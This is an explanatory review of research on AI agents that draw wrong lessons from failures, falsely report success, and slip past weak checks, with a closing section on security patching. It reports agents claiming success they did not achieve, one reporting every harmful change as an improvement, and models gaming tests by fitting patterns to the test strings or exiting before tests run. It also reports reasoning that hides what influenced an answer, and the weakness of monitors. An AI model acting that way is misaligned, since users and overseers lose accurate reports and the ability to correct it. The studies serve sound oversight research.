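Eleven current models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from the failure. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases, although they had the same log and also knew of the failure. The lesson contained no new evidence, so its wording must have made the difference.

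The effect was 4.2 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points when it didn't. Without that statement, a failure could reasonably be taken as a sign that the tool had just broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, accounted for most of the effect, which reached 35 points in one of them. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Nakayashiki ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices.

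The lesson-writing prompt, taken from a published memory system called ReasoningBank, was part of the problem. ReasoningBank uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The failure instruction asks for recovery procedures, which implies that something needs fixing. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single instruction for both outcomes that also allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

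The experiment shows that a false lesson can change later decisions even when the evidence against it is available. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because real agents may rarely face such a choice, and they usually read several memories at once.

### Checking a lesson before storing it

One remedy is to let a program collect the evidence. Dixit and colleagues wrote a parser that lists repeated actions and every action for which the game reported that nothing happened, then adds the list to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. But the new prompt also restated the task, which would make the object easy to name. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, compared with two without memory. In the extra task, it had been following a search plan from a different room, and the list of failed actions apparently helped it drop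 the plan. On four programming problems, every new reflection named the actual error, but the number solved stayed at two.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the model that writes the lesson must cite, for each decision it singles out, a later event that shows whether the decision was right or wrong. It must also state when the resulting advice does not apply. The citation requirement would have caught the mug diagnosis, since nothing in the transcript showed that the search order mattered. A model can still cite a real observation and draw the wrong conclusion from it, as the models did after a chance failure.

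Testing the lesson is a stronger check. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each new lesson before storing it, by comparing the agent's results with and without it on several groups of test cases. Some lessons helped with the original task but made results worse on others, often because they were too general, and narrowing their scope fixed some of them. The method needs a reliable way to score the test cases. Without one, an agent that judges its own runs can fill its memory with lessons that are consistent with each other but wrong, which the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls the self-confirmation trap.

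### Reports of success that are false

A false report of success at the end of a task also prevents correction, because nothing prompts the user or the harness to try again. Advani counted such reports in 9,876 published conversations from τ²-bench, where eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 handled simulated customer-service requests. The final database was wrong in 1,730 of these conversations, and Advani used word patterns to sort them by whether the agent's last message claimed success or admitted a problem.

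| Domain | Failed conversations | Claimed success | Admitted a problem | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

This comes to about one in ten airline and retail conversations. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a model trained to reason at length doesn't necessarily report its results more accurately.

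The word patterns could overcount false reports. If an agent makes a refund that the rules forbid and truthfully reports it, the conversation is flagged because it failed and the message claims success, but the report is true. People who read 100 of the flagged conversations in full agreed with the label in 92, which suggests that such cases are uncommon.

The rate may be low in telecoms because the simulated customer in that domain can also operate the phone and see whether it works, and so is likely to object to a false claim. Advani calls this a hypothesis, because telecoms is the only such domain in the benchmark and differs from the others in many ways.

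A second set of results doesn't depend on interpreting messages. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani examined two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, running on four older models such as GPT-4o. When these agents failed a task and reported a status, they reported "success" 75.8% of the time. From the paper's counts, we calculate that 71% of all their success reports (1,425 of 2,014) were false. Two other designs never reported failure, so their status contained no information.

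Agents also carry on after the environment has explicitly reported an error. Zhang and colleagues include a category of such transcripts, with errors such as a failing test on a software fix. They scored each model's next step as they did in their test of repeated actions. Submitting the fix without dealing with the failed test counts as ignoring the error. The table also gives the rates for transcripts in which a step failed without an error message, like the one with the misdirected password.

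| Model | Ignored a reported error | Ignored an unreported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 39.7% |

The first column covers every kind of reported error in the category, not just premature submissions, and the two columns use different tasks. Still, an explicit error message seems to have helped most of these models less than one might expect.

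Having another model read the transcript was a weak safeguard in Advani's tests, where five judge models had to tell false successes from real ones in τ²-bench. Each judge's score was how often it would rank a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.64, and giving the judge the benchmark's list of expected actions didn't improve it. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished.

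A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled conversations scored 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, and a classifier trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones. For anything important, the harness should check the database directly.

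### Whether the stated reason drove the action

Shinn and colleagues suggested that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intent before it uses a tool. That works only if the agent acts for the reasons it writes down.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and gave them to reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's influence in most of them.

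One objection is that these hints were very easy to use. A model can copy an answer from the metadata without writing anything down, so its reasoning may not mention the hint. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that took several steps to decode, and the models almost always wrote out those steps. Written reasoning therefore seems to be good evidence of long calculations but a poor guide to whether a simple hint influenced the answer.

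Both studies used models that are now old and tested answers to questions rather than long tasks with tools. But agents are exposed to many small nudges, including stored lessons. Nakayashiki's design could be used to test agents, because swapping one lesson for another isolates the lesson's influence, and each model had to give a reason for its choice. If the lesson changed the choice but the model didn't mention it in its reason, the reason was incomplete.

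Bad reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued at length that an action should have worked, then told the customer that it had worked, without checking the database. That reasoning was ungrounded, but it may be a faithful account of how the model arrived at its false report. Only an experiment that changed the reasoning or the prompt could show whether it is.

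### A critic that looks before it judges

A critic that reads only the transcript may repeat any mistakes in the agent's account of events. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave the critic access to the application. The harness restores a copy of the environment to the current step, and the critic's instructions are to stop pursuing the task and check the agent's work against the live state. It may read but not change anything. It then writes a critique and a verdict, and if the verdict is "incorrect", it adds a corrected next action. If it finds nothing wrong, the agent continues.

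Li and colleagues compared this with three other ways of correcting an agent mid-task. The agent's model can reflect on the transcript, an adviser can read the transcript along with a note about common failures on other tasks, or a stronger model can choose the next action. The researchers restarted 1,864 recorded runs from every step with every method, producing about 82,000 continuations. They used the results to train a monitor that decides when to intervene. The table shows the gain for Gemma-4-31B, in points on each benchmark's own scale. The first figure is for a monitor that reviews a finished run and rolls it back, and the second is for one that intervenes while the agent works.

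| Method | AppWorld | Household tasks | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Critic with access | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Adviser with failure note | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |

The critic did better than reflection in four of the six comparisons. The adviser did best in all six without looking at the application, so knowing how an agent tends to fail may be more useful than seeing the current state. Some of the critic's gain may come from the second try, since a monitor that rolled back finished runs without adding any message raised scores by 4.6 points on the household tasks and 2.4 in the shop. The same critic was not tested without access to the environment, so the results don't show how much that access contributed.

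A critic may also fail to inspect the application before giving its verdict. The critic used about three model calls per intervention with Gemma, compared with one for reflection, but averaged 1.06 with the other agent model, Qwen3.6-35B. If each inspection takes a separate call, Qwen's critic nearly always gave its verdict without checking anything. A harness could prevent this by rejecting any critique that doesn't cite a fresh observation.

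Correcting an agent that is doing well can also make it fail, which is the same problem as revising answers that are already right. When Li and colleagues intervened at a random step of runs that would have succeeded, every method lowered the completion rate on AppWorld, by as much as 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. They therefore limit the share of successful runs in which their monitor can intervene.

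A critic with access to the application can catch false claims of success and false beliefs about the current state, because it can check whether a refund is missing or the wrong chat is open. It is less able to catch a wrong diagnosis, because the current state often doesn't show why an earlier step failed, and a critic that can only read can't run an experiment to find out. It can't tell whether a stated reason drove an action, because the application doesn't record that, and it can't tell what the user meant by an ambiguous request.

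### False explanations that still help

The mug agent's second attempt worked even though its diagnosis was wrong, so one could argue that an unsupported explanation matters little as long as the next attempt succeeds. Shinn and colleagues also found that on HotpotQA, with the relevant passages supplied, adding a written reflection to the record of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points more than the record alone did. That test didn't measure whether the reflections were true, only whether the answers improved.

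Li and colleagues also found that a model reviewing failed but recoverable runs usually placed the first error in the last third, although intervening helped most in the middle. Intervening at a step judged incorrect helped less than intervening at one judged correct. Tyen and colleagues had earlier found that rewriting a solution from a random step repaired some wrong answers. A correction can work by making the agent try something different, even if it doesn't identify the mistake.

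The reply is convincing when the agent retries once, a reliable check tests the result, and the harness then discards the explanation. It fails if the harness stores the explanation, because the agent may then apply it to tasks where nobody has tested it. It also fails if a person relies on the explanation, for example to decide which tool to repair. A harness can keep much of the benefit by storing the agent's observations separately from the agent's explanation of the failure.

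## What an oracle is, and what happens when a weaker check replaces it

An oracle is a reliable test of an agent's result. With one, an agent can act on a wrong explanation and still finish its task. Many tasks have no oracle, so the harness has to rely on a weaker check, and it usually lets the agent retry until an answer passes. The more wrong answers the agent submits, the more likely the check is to accept one.

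### Four requirements

To count as an oracle, a check should pass few wrong answers and reject few right ones. It should be independent of the agent, so that one misunderstanding can't make both the answer and the verdict wrong. It should also test what the user asked for, not just something that usually goes with it.

A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof, is close to an oracle. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses it as its example of an oracle because it never accepts an invalid proof. But the agent may have proved a different theorem from the one the user intended.

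Unit tests are weaker because they try only some inputs. A program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input, such as an empty list. Tests that the agent wrote itself are also not independent.

A model judge often lacks access to the facts it needs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists typical mistakes by judges that review an agent's work on a phone. These judges pass attempts that end on a screen resembling the right one, or that ignore a condition such as "cheapest". They also reject successful attempts when the change isn't visible, such as the deletion of a database entry.

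Hiding an agent's confident claims from the judge doesn't solve the problem. When Advani removed the agent's closing message, and also everything else the agent had written, the judges still did only slightly better than guessing on the customer-service conversations. They did even worse on AppWorld, but that test compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. Both groups had failed, so even a perfect judge would have had no reason to rank one above the other.

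Agreement among samples means drawing several answers from a model and keeping the most common one. This removes random errors but not those that recur across samples. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. The method also needs answers that a program can easily compare, which rules out most essays and code.

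A person's approval is independent of the model, and the person who set the task knows best what they meant. But someone who reads only the agent's report may approve a false one, and even an expert can't always predict what a change will do. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites research on website experiments in which, by some counts, about two-thirds of ideas that experts found plausible had no effect or did harm. A person is a better check when they can see the result, such as whether their phone now works.

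### How retrying turns a small error rate into a large one

Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$. The check passes a share $a$ of right answers (the true-pass rate) and a share $f$ of wrong ones (the false-pass rate). On any attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is $pa$, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is $(1-p)f$. If the loop stops at the first pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

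$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

Even when a check seems fairly good, with $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, its value depends heavily on how often the agent is right.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance of a pass within ten attempts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | 90% |
| 20% | 96% | 70% |
| 2% | 71% | 16% |
| 0% | 65% | 0% |

The last row describes an impossible task, so every pass is false. The chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

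The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{f}.$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $a/f$, which is 9.5 here. If the agent is right 2% of the time, $a/f$ would have to be about 930 for 95% of accepted answers to be right. With $a$ at 95%, that means a false-pass rate $f$ of about 0.1%. Raising $a$ to 100% would barely help.

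With $p$, $a$ and $f$ fixed, extra attempts produce more accepted answers without changing the share that are right. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and a long run of rejections suggests that the task is hard. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt for half of its tasks and no chance for the rest. With the same check, 76% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are right, but only 26% of those that pass on the fifth, after four rejections, are. A harness should therefore treat a late pass as weaker evidence that the answer is right.

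The calculation also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. If a test suite doesn't include an empty list, it will pass every program that fails only on empty lists, and running the suite again won't catch the fault.

### Repeated sampling on programming problems

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They had each model write at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They accepted the programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which of those were correct.

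Programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often, as the formula predicts for a low $p$. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. This happens whenever a smaller share of the weak model's accepted answers are correct than of the strong model's first attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a cost of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Computing was free, yet the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. We can see why from the expected value of one more attempt, where $C$ is the cost of accepting a wrong answer:

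$$pa - (1-p)fC.$$

With the rates in the table, an agent that is right 20% of the time should attempt a problem only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 2.4 times the benefit of a right one. For an agent that is right 2% of the time, the limit is about a fifth of the benefit. If every problem were equally hard, the best number of attempts would be either zero or unlimited. When difficulty varies, a few attempts can be best because the easier problems pass early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

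The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the effect came from problems that had poor tests. People wrote those tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open what would happen if a model wrote them.

The *Reflexion* experiments offer some evidence, because the agent wrote its own tests. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval but lowered it on the Python version of MBPP, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to false passes, which are wrong programs that passed the agent's tests. These made up 16.3% of the passing programs on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval.

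Those percentages are shares of accepted programs, so they aren't the false-pass rate $f$, which is a share of wrong programs. We can estimate $f$ from another of the paper's figures, which is that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests were actually right. If a share $x$ of all programs passed, overall accuracy is

$$0.837x + 0.59(1-x).$$

Setting this to GPT-4's 80.1% gives an $x$ of about 0.85. About 20% of all programs are then wrong, and about 14% are wrong but passed, so $f$ is about 70%. Using Reflexion's final score of 77.1% instead gives an $f$ of 52%. On MBPP, the agent's tests apparently let through at least half of the wrong programs. The same calculation for HumanEval gives 5–14%.

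False passes can't be the whole explanation, because Reflexion raised the score on the Rust version of MBPP from 70.9% to 75.4% even though about 16% of accepted programs were also wrong there. The difference is partly due to the starting scores. About 84% of accepted programs were right in both languages, which is well above the starting score of 70.9% in Rust but only slightly above the 80.1% in Python.

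False rejections probably contributed too. More than half of the rejected MBPP programs were correct, and an agent that revises its previous answer may damage a correct program after a false rejection. Shinn and colleagues consider false rejections less serious than false passes, because the agent may recognise a bad test and keep its program, whereas a false pass ends the loop. Stroebl and colleagues also treat them as minor, since a model can produce another sample instead of revising the rejected one.

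### Agents that score their own progress

Some agents work in cycles for days, and the harness has to decide after each cycle whether to keep the latest change. Park and Choi tested who should make that decision. Their agent edited a signup website to get more people to complete the form. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the site, including page size and the number of steps. It ran on a separate network, so the agent could not read or alter the score.

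The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to accept a change. In the first, the harness relied on the agent's own report. In the second, a stronger model read the full files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to reject by default and was warned that decorative additions could reduce signups. In the third, the harness accepted a change only if the simulated signups rose. Each version ran three times for six cycles, and rejected changes were undone.

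| Who decided | Harmful changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The external score | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three versions improved the site, which started with about 33 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, and its next three, which added customer quotes and similar material, lowered them by 13. The agent reported all six changes as improvements.

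The stronger model's percentages correspond to accepting 4 of 10 harmful changes and 5 of 8 improvements, so 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. Its ratio $a/f$ is only about 1.6. The ratio for the agent's own report is 1, which means the report contained no information about whether a change had worked.

The result may be built into the design, because the external score makes no mistakes by definition and the stronger model had no way to find out how much each feature mattered in this simulator. Park and Choi reply that real websites are also hard to predict, and they claim only that the gap exists, not that it would be this large elsewhere. They also ran a control task with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files. The stronger model made no mistakes on that task, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own word achieved nothing. The stronger model's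 failure on the first task therefore came from missing information rather than poor judgement.

This is a small pilot with one agent model. Park and Choi also changed their measure after drafting their plan. The original measure counted only accepted changes that had no effect, and all three versions score zero on it because every change mistakenly accepted on the signup task did harm.

The external score was also flawed because the simulator, though independent and exact, didn't cover everything the owner of a real site would want. When the agent removed email verification, signups rose by 7, but the stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. The rejection counts as a mistake in the experiment, although many site owners would have made the same choice.

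### Failing examples as feedback

An oracle can return more than a pass or a fail, but in the signup experiment the extra detail made little difference. The final result was 113 signups when the harness gave the agent numbers and 110 when it reported only its decision to accept or reject each change.

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, found a large difference on another kind of task. They asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of text and not others, from 30 descriptions. For each description, the harness used a reference pattern to generate 12 strings that the answer should match and 12 that it shouldn't. The model had up to four attempts at each.

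| Feedback after a failed attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt only) | 5 of 30 |
| General request to correct the answer | 8 of 30 |
| Number of failed tests | 7 of 30 |
| Up to four failing strings | 27 of 30 |

The failing strings showed whether the pattern was too broad or too narrow. This was especially useful because the first attempts already handled 71% of the test strings correctly on average, so many needed only a small change. On the grid puzzles Moghe and Chin studied, similarly precise feedback added less than a point, perhaps because the agent often had the wrong idea altogether.

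But the failing strings came from the same 24 strings that the harness used to score the answer, so a model could pass by patching its pattern to fit those strings. With up to seven attempts, the model passed all 30 tasks. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for new strings on which the model's pattern and the reference pattern disagreed, and gave the model up to two more chances to repair each pattern. Seven of the 30 patterns still failed. They didn't apply this harder test to the other kinds of feedback, so the comparison in the table may overstate the advantage of failing examples.

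A reference pattern may also fail to match what its description asked for. One description asked for text that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model's first accepted pattern matched any text containing "dog", which seems a fair reading. The repaired version matches "dog" but not "hotdog". Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy count this as a repair because it brings the pattern closer to the reference.

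### Rule violations that produce no error

A tool's confirmation is reliable evidence that an action took place, but not that the action was allowed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this gap in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent breaks policy by cancelling a ticket, the tool still returns a normal confirmation.

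With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. Retrying can't fix such a failure, because neither the agent nor the harness gets a signal that a retry is needed. The agent completed 29.6% of tasks in an average run, but only 8% in every one of the five runs.

Reddy and colleagues added four policy checks that compared each proposed change with the database and the rules. Success rose to 42.0%, and the share of tasks completed in all five runs rose to 26%. A second experiment with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked a change, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

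In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The checks relied on the booking record, and agents that had them handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Agents without the checks did so in at most one of 16.

A fixed program isn't an oracle if someone has encoded the rule incorrectly. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42, so it mostly stopped calls that the agent needed to make. Removing the cancellation check from a set of five candidate checks lowered the success rate, while removing any one of the others raised it.

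A correct policy check is an oracle only for its own rule. It can't confirm that the agent has finished the task, or show the agent how to finish after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. The checks also didn't help in the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden actions. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries.

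The checks were written from the policy but tested on only one set of airline tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. Part of the gain may also come from the explanations given with each refusal. A stronger agent, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but there was no second experiment to confirm this.

### Self-questioning as an oracle

Some questions have answers that no program or database can check. For these, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) proposes structured self-questioning, which it classes as a kind of oracle. Dastidar founded Leni, the company that makes the tested system, and nobody has independently repeated the evaluation.

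The method targets questions with a false premise, such as a request to apply an accounting method that doesn't exist. Before answering, the system splits the question into claims. A small model trained for the purpose then sorts them into those it recognises as valid, those that sound plausible but that it can't recognise, and those that are real but misapplied. If it finds an invented claim, a larger model explains the problem and suggests what the user may have meant.

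On 100 questions with invented premises, the system rejected 98% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the larger model, compared with 91% for the best model on its own. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 87%. These rates rely on the judgments of three language models. The system also answered 100 legitimate expert questions without rejecting any, but those questions weren't designed to resemble the trick ones, so they don't show how it would treat a real method that sounds invented.

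It does less well on independence. The small model learned its task from examples by Claude Opus 4.6, which also writes some of the answers, so the two may miss the same errors. Some separation seems to help, because correct rejections fell by 4 to 5 points when the answering model asked the questions itself. That comparison used single runs, and Dastidar did not test an unrelated large model in the same role.

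The procedure's clearest failure is that it checks only the premises of a question, so an answer to a sound question can still be wrong. It also can't supply a missing fact. If a real method is too obscure for the model to have learned, the model can't distinguish it from an invented one, however carefully it questions itself. A literature search could show whether the method exists.

Self-questioning is a stand-in check, not an oracle, even though it made few mistakes in the test. Its error rates apply only to questions like those tested, and on a new subject someone would need an external source of truth to find out whether they still hold. It does appear to be good at catching invented premises. Dastidar's own comparison of oracle types describes it as having "no external oracle".

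An external source doesn't guarantee a good check either. For spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar's system recalculates every formula in a separate program, and a small model compares the results with the user's request. In 397 tasks, it flagged only 8 of the 40 incorrect workbooks and none of the correct ones. As a result, 92% of the workbooks it approved were correct, compared with 90% of all workbooks. Recalculation reliably shows what a formula produces, but the model still had to judge whether that was what the user wanted. Dastidar has not yet sorted the 32 misses by cause, so it isn't clear how many came from that judgement.

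## Security work, where often nothing can confirm the answer

If an input crashes a program, the program has a flaw, and anyone can check this by running the program on that input again. But passing tests can't show that no flaws remain, unless the program accepts so few inputs that someone can try them all. A security agent can therefore often confirm that a flaw it found is real, but it can rarely confirm that it has found every flaw.

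If a share $p$ of all inputs triggers a flaw, the chance that $n$ random inputs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A million random tests without a failure therefore make it unlikely that more than about three inputs in a million are dangerous. This gives little assurance against an attacker, who searches for the rare inputs that trigger the flaw. If a flaw appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a million random tests have a 99.98% chance of missing it. Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, do better by steering towards code they haven't reached yet, but they can't try every input.

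The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations, met this problem in 2026, when a security scan proved a poor guide to how many flaws remained in their code. They received the scan in May from Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. Only one of its findings proved to be a vulnerability, according to curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. Later that month the project had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and by 12 June it had 18, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reports.

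The table orders security tasks roughly from the easiest result to check to the hardest.

| Task | Feedback the agent gets | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | A crash report to compare with the original | A crash caused by another flaw |
| Repairing a flaw | Whether the known crash is gone and the tests pass | A patch that only hides the crash or breaks something untested |
| Reporting an unknown flaw | A reproducible fault, and later a maintainer's verdict | An ordinary bug labelled as a vulnerability |
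| Judging code safe | No findings from tests or scans | Code with a flaw that nobody has found |
| Sorting alerts | An analyst's label, if anything | A real problem dismissed as harmless |
| Writing an access rule | An error when the rule blocks a legitimate request | A rule that also allows requests it shouldn't |

### Reproducing a known flaw

Maintainers need an input that triggers a reported flaw, both to confirm the report and to test the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training agents to produce such inputs for documented flaws in open-source software. The check on each input also determined the training reward, so errors in the check would have reinforced the wrong behaviour.

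Accepting any crash would not have worked, because large C and C++ projects can have dozens of ways to crash. CyberGym, an existing benchmark, accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. If the patch is incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and fails the check. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the verdict. Xiaomi rejected language models as judges too, because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs. The report gives no error rates for either method.

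Xiaomi instead used sanitizers, tools that developers build into a program to detect errors such as illegal memory access and report where they happened. An input passes only if its crash matches the original sanitizer report on both the type of flaw, such as a write past the end of a block of memory, and the place in the project's own code where the program crashed. The check only compares text, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same crash. The agent's task description comes from the same report, whereas CyberGym's descriptions were written by a language model and were often too vague or wrong.

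This is close to an oracle, but only for a narrow question. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes five separate memory flaws in one function that differed only by line number. A check that recorded the function but not the line could not tell them apart. Checks can also reject correct inputs. One flaw in the final caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid inputs.

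Many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that the curl project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, and only 14 came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Sanitizers mainly detect mistakes of that kind, so they would probably miss most of the other 67.

### Patches that pass every test

An agent repairing a flaw usually has an input that triggers it and tests for the program's normal behaviour. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch plausible if the input no longer crashes the program and the tests pass. A correct patch must also remove the underlying flaw and preserve behaviour that the tests don't cover. Plausible but incorrect patches predate AI agents. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites an incomplete fix in PyYAML, a widely used Python library, that later let attackers run their own code.

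The AI Cyber Challenge measured this gap because its organisers reviewed patches by hand. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored challenges contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. The manual review that decided the scores took place after the competition, so the agents could not learn from it.

According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, its system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and received credit for 31. It ran several repair agents on each flaw and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed the automatic checks, even if the patch was wrong.

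Zhang, Park and colleagues, some of whom had competed in the final, later tested two simpler agents on the same 63 flaws. The agents used models from around the time of the competition. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check.

| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Found wrong by experts | Correct |
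|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

The counts appear to refer to flaws rather than single patches, because the last column matches the number of flaws each agent fixed. If so, Claude Code failed to fix 30 flaws, and the automatic checks still accepted a patch for 20 of them. For MultiRetrieval, the checks accepted a patch for 26 of the 32 flaws it failed to fix. The agents had several attempts at each flaw, so these are not false-pass rates for a single patch, but the checks gave little protection when an agent could keep trying.

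Some of the wrong patches dealt with the crash but not its cause. For example, an agent would stop an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on repetitions, without correcting the fault that kept the loop running. Other patches closed one route to the flaw and left another open. In the mongoose library, the crash reports didn't show that there was also a combined copy of the source code, so agents patched only the files named in the reports.

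Other patches stopped the crash but broke something else. One made an image decoder produce the wrong colours along edges, and another created a memory leak. Some failures required specialist knowledge to spot, such as a patch that mixed up the length stated in a network packet with the length the program has verified.

The competing systems varied widely in accuracy. By the study's count, 83.8% of the winner's patches and 79.2% of the runner-up's were correct. Two other teams scored 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. A fifth system, Shellphish's, reached 100%. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but it also filtered its patches strictly and faced a different mix of flaws. The more accurate systems tested patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch.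 The study didn't test these methods separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The scoring rules also penalized wrong patches only lightly. A team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge. But a maintainer who ships a patch that doesn't work may leave users exposed while telling them they are safe.

Results outside the competition are similar. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of 319 patches were fully correct, and another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. If a harness had checked only whether the program still worked, about 29% of the patches it accepted would have been insecure. Even the 24.8% may be too high, because the study counted a patch as secure if a known attack input no longer worked. By a similar standard, the best of twelve models in *VulnRepairEval* fixed 21.7% of 23 flaws in Python software, as *Helpful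 or Harmful?* (2026) reports. These studies and the competition largely measured older models, so current agents may do better.

Training on test results can make the problem worse. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a training run in which a model learned to end the program before the tests could run. Xiaomi's reviewers found subtler changes when a model's only reward came from tests. Its patches increasingly suppressed error messages and relaxed input validation, which often keeps attackers out. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that adding a grader that compared the patches for quality led to smaller and more precise ones, but it gives no counts for this.

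### Bug reports that only a maintainer can confirm

An agent that reports a new flaw has no original crash to compare it with. It can often show that the program misbehaves, but whether the fault is a vulnerability depends on how people use the program and on the guarantees in its documentation, and the maintainers usually make that judgment.

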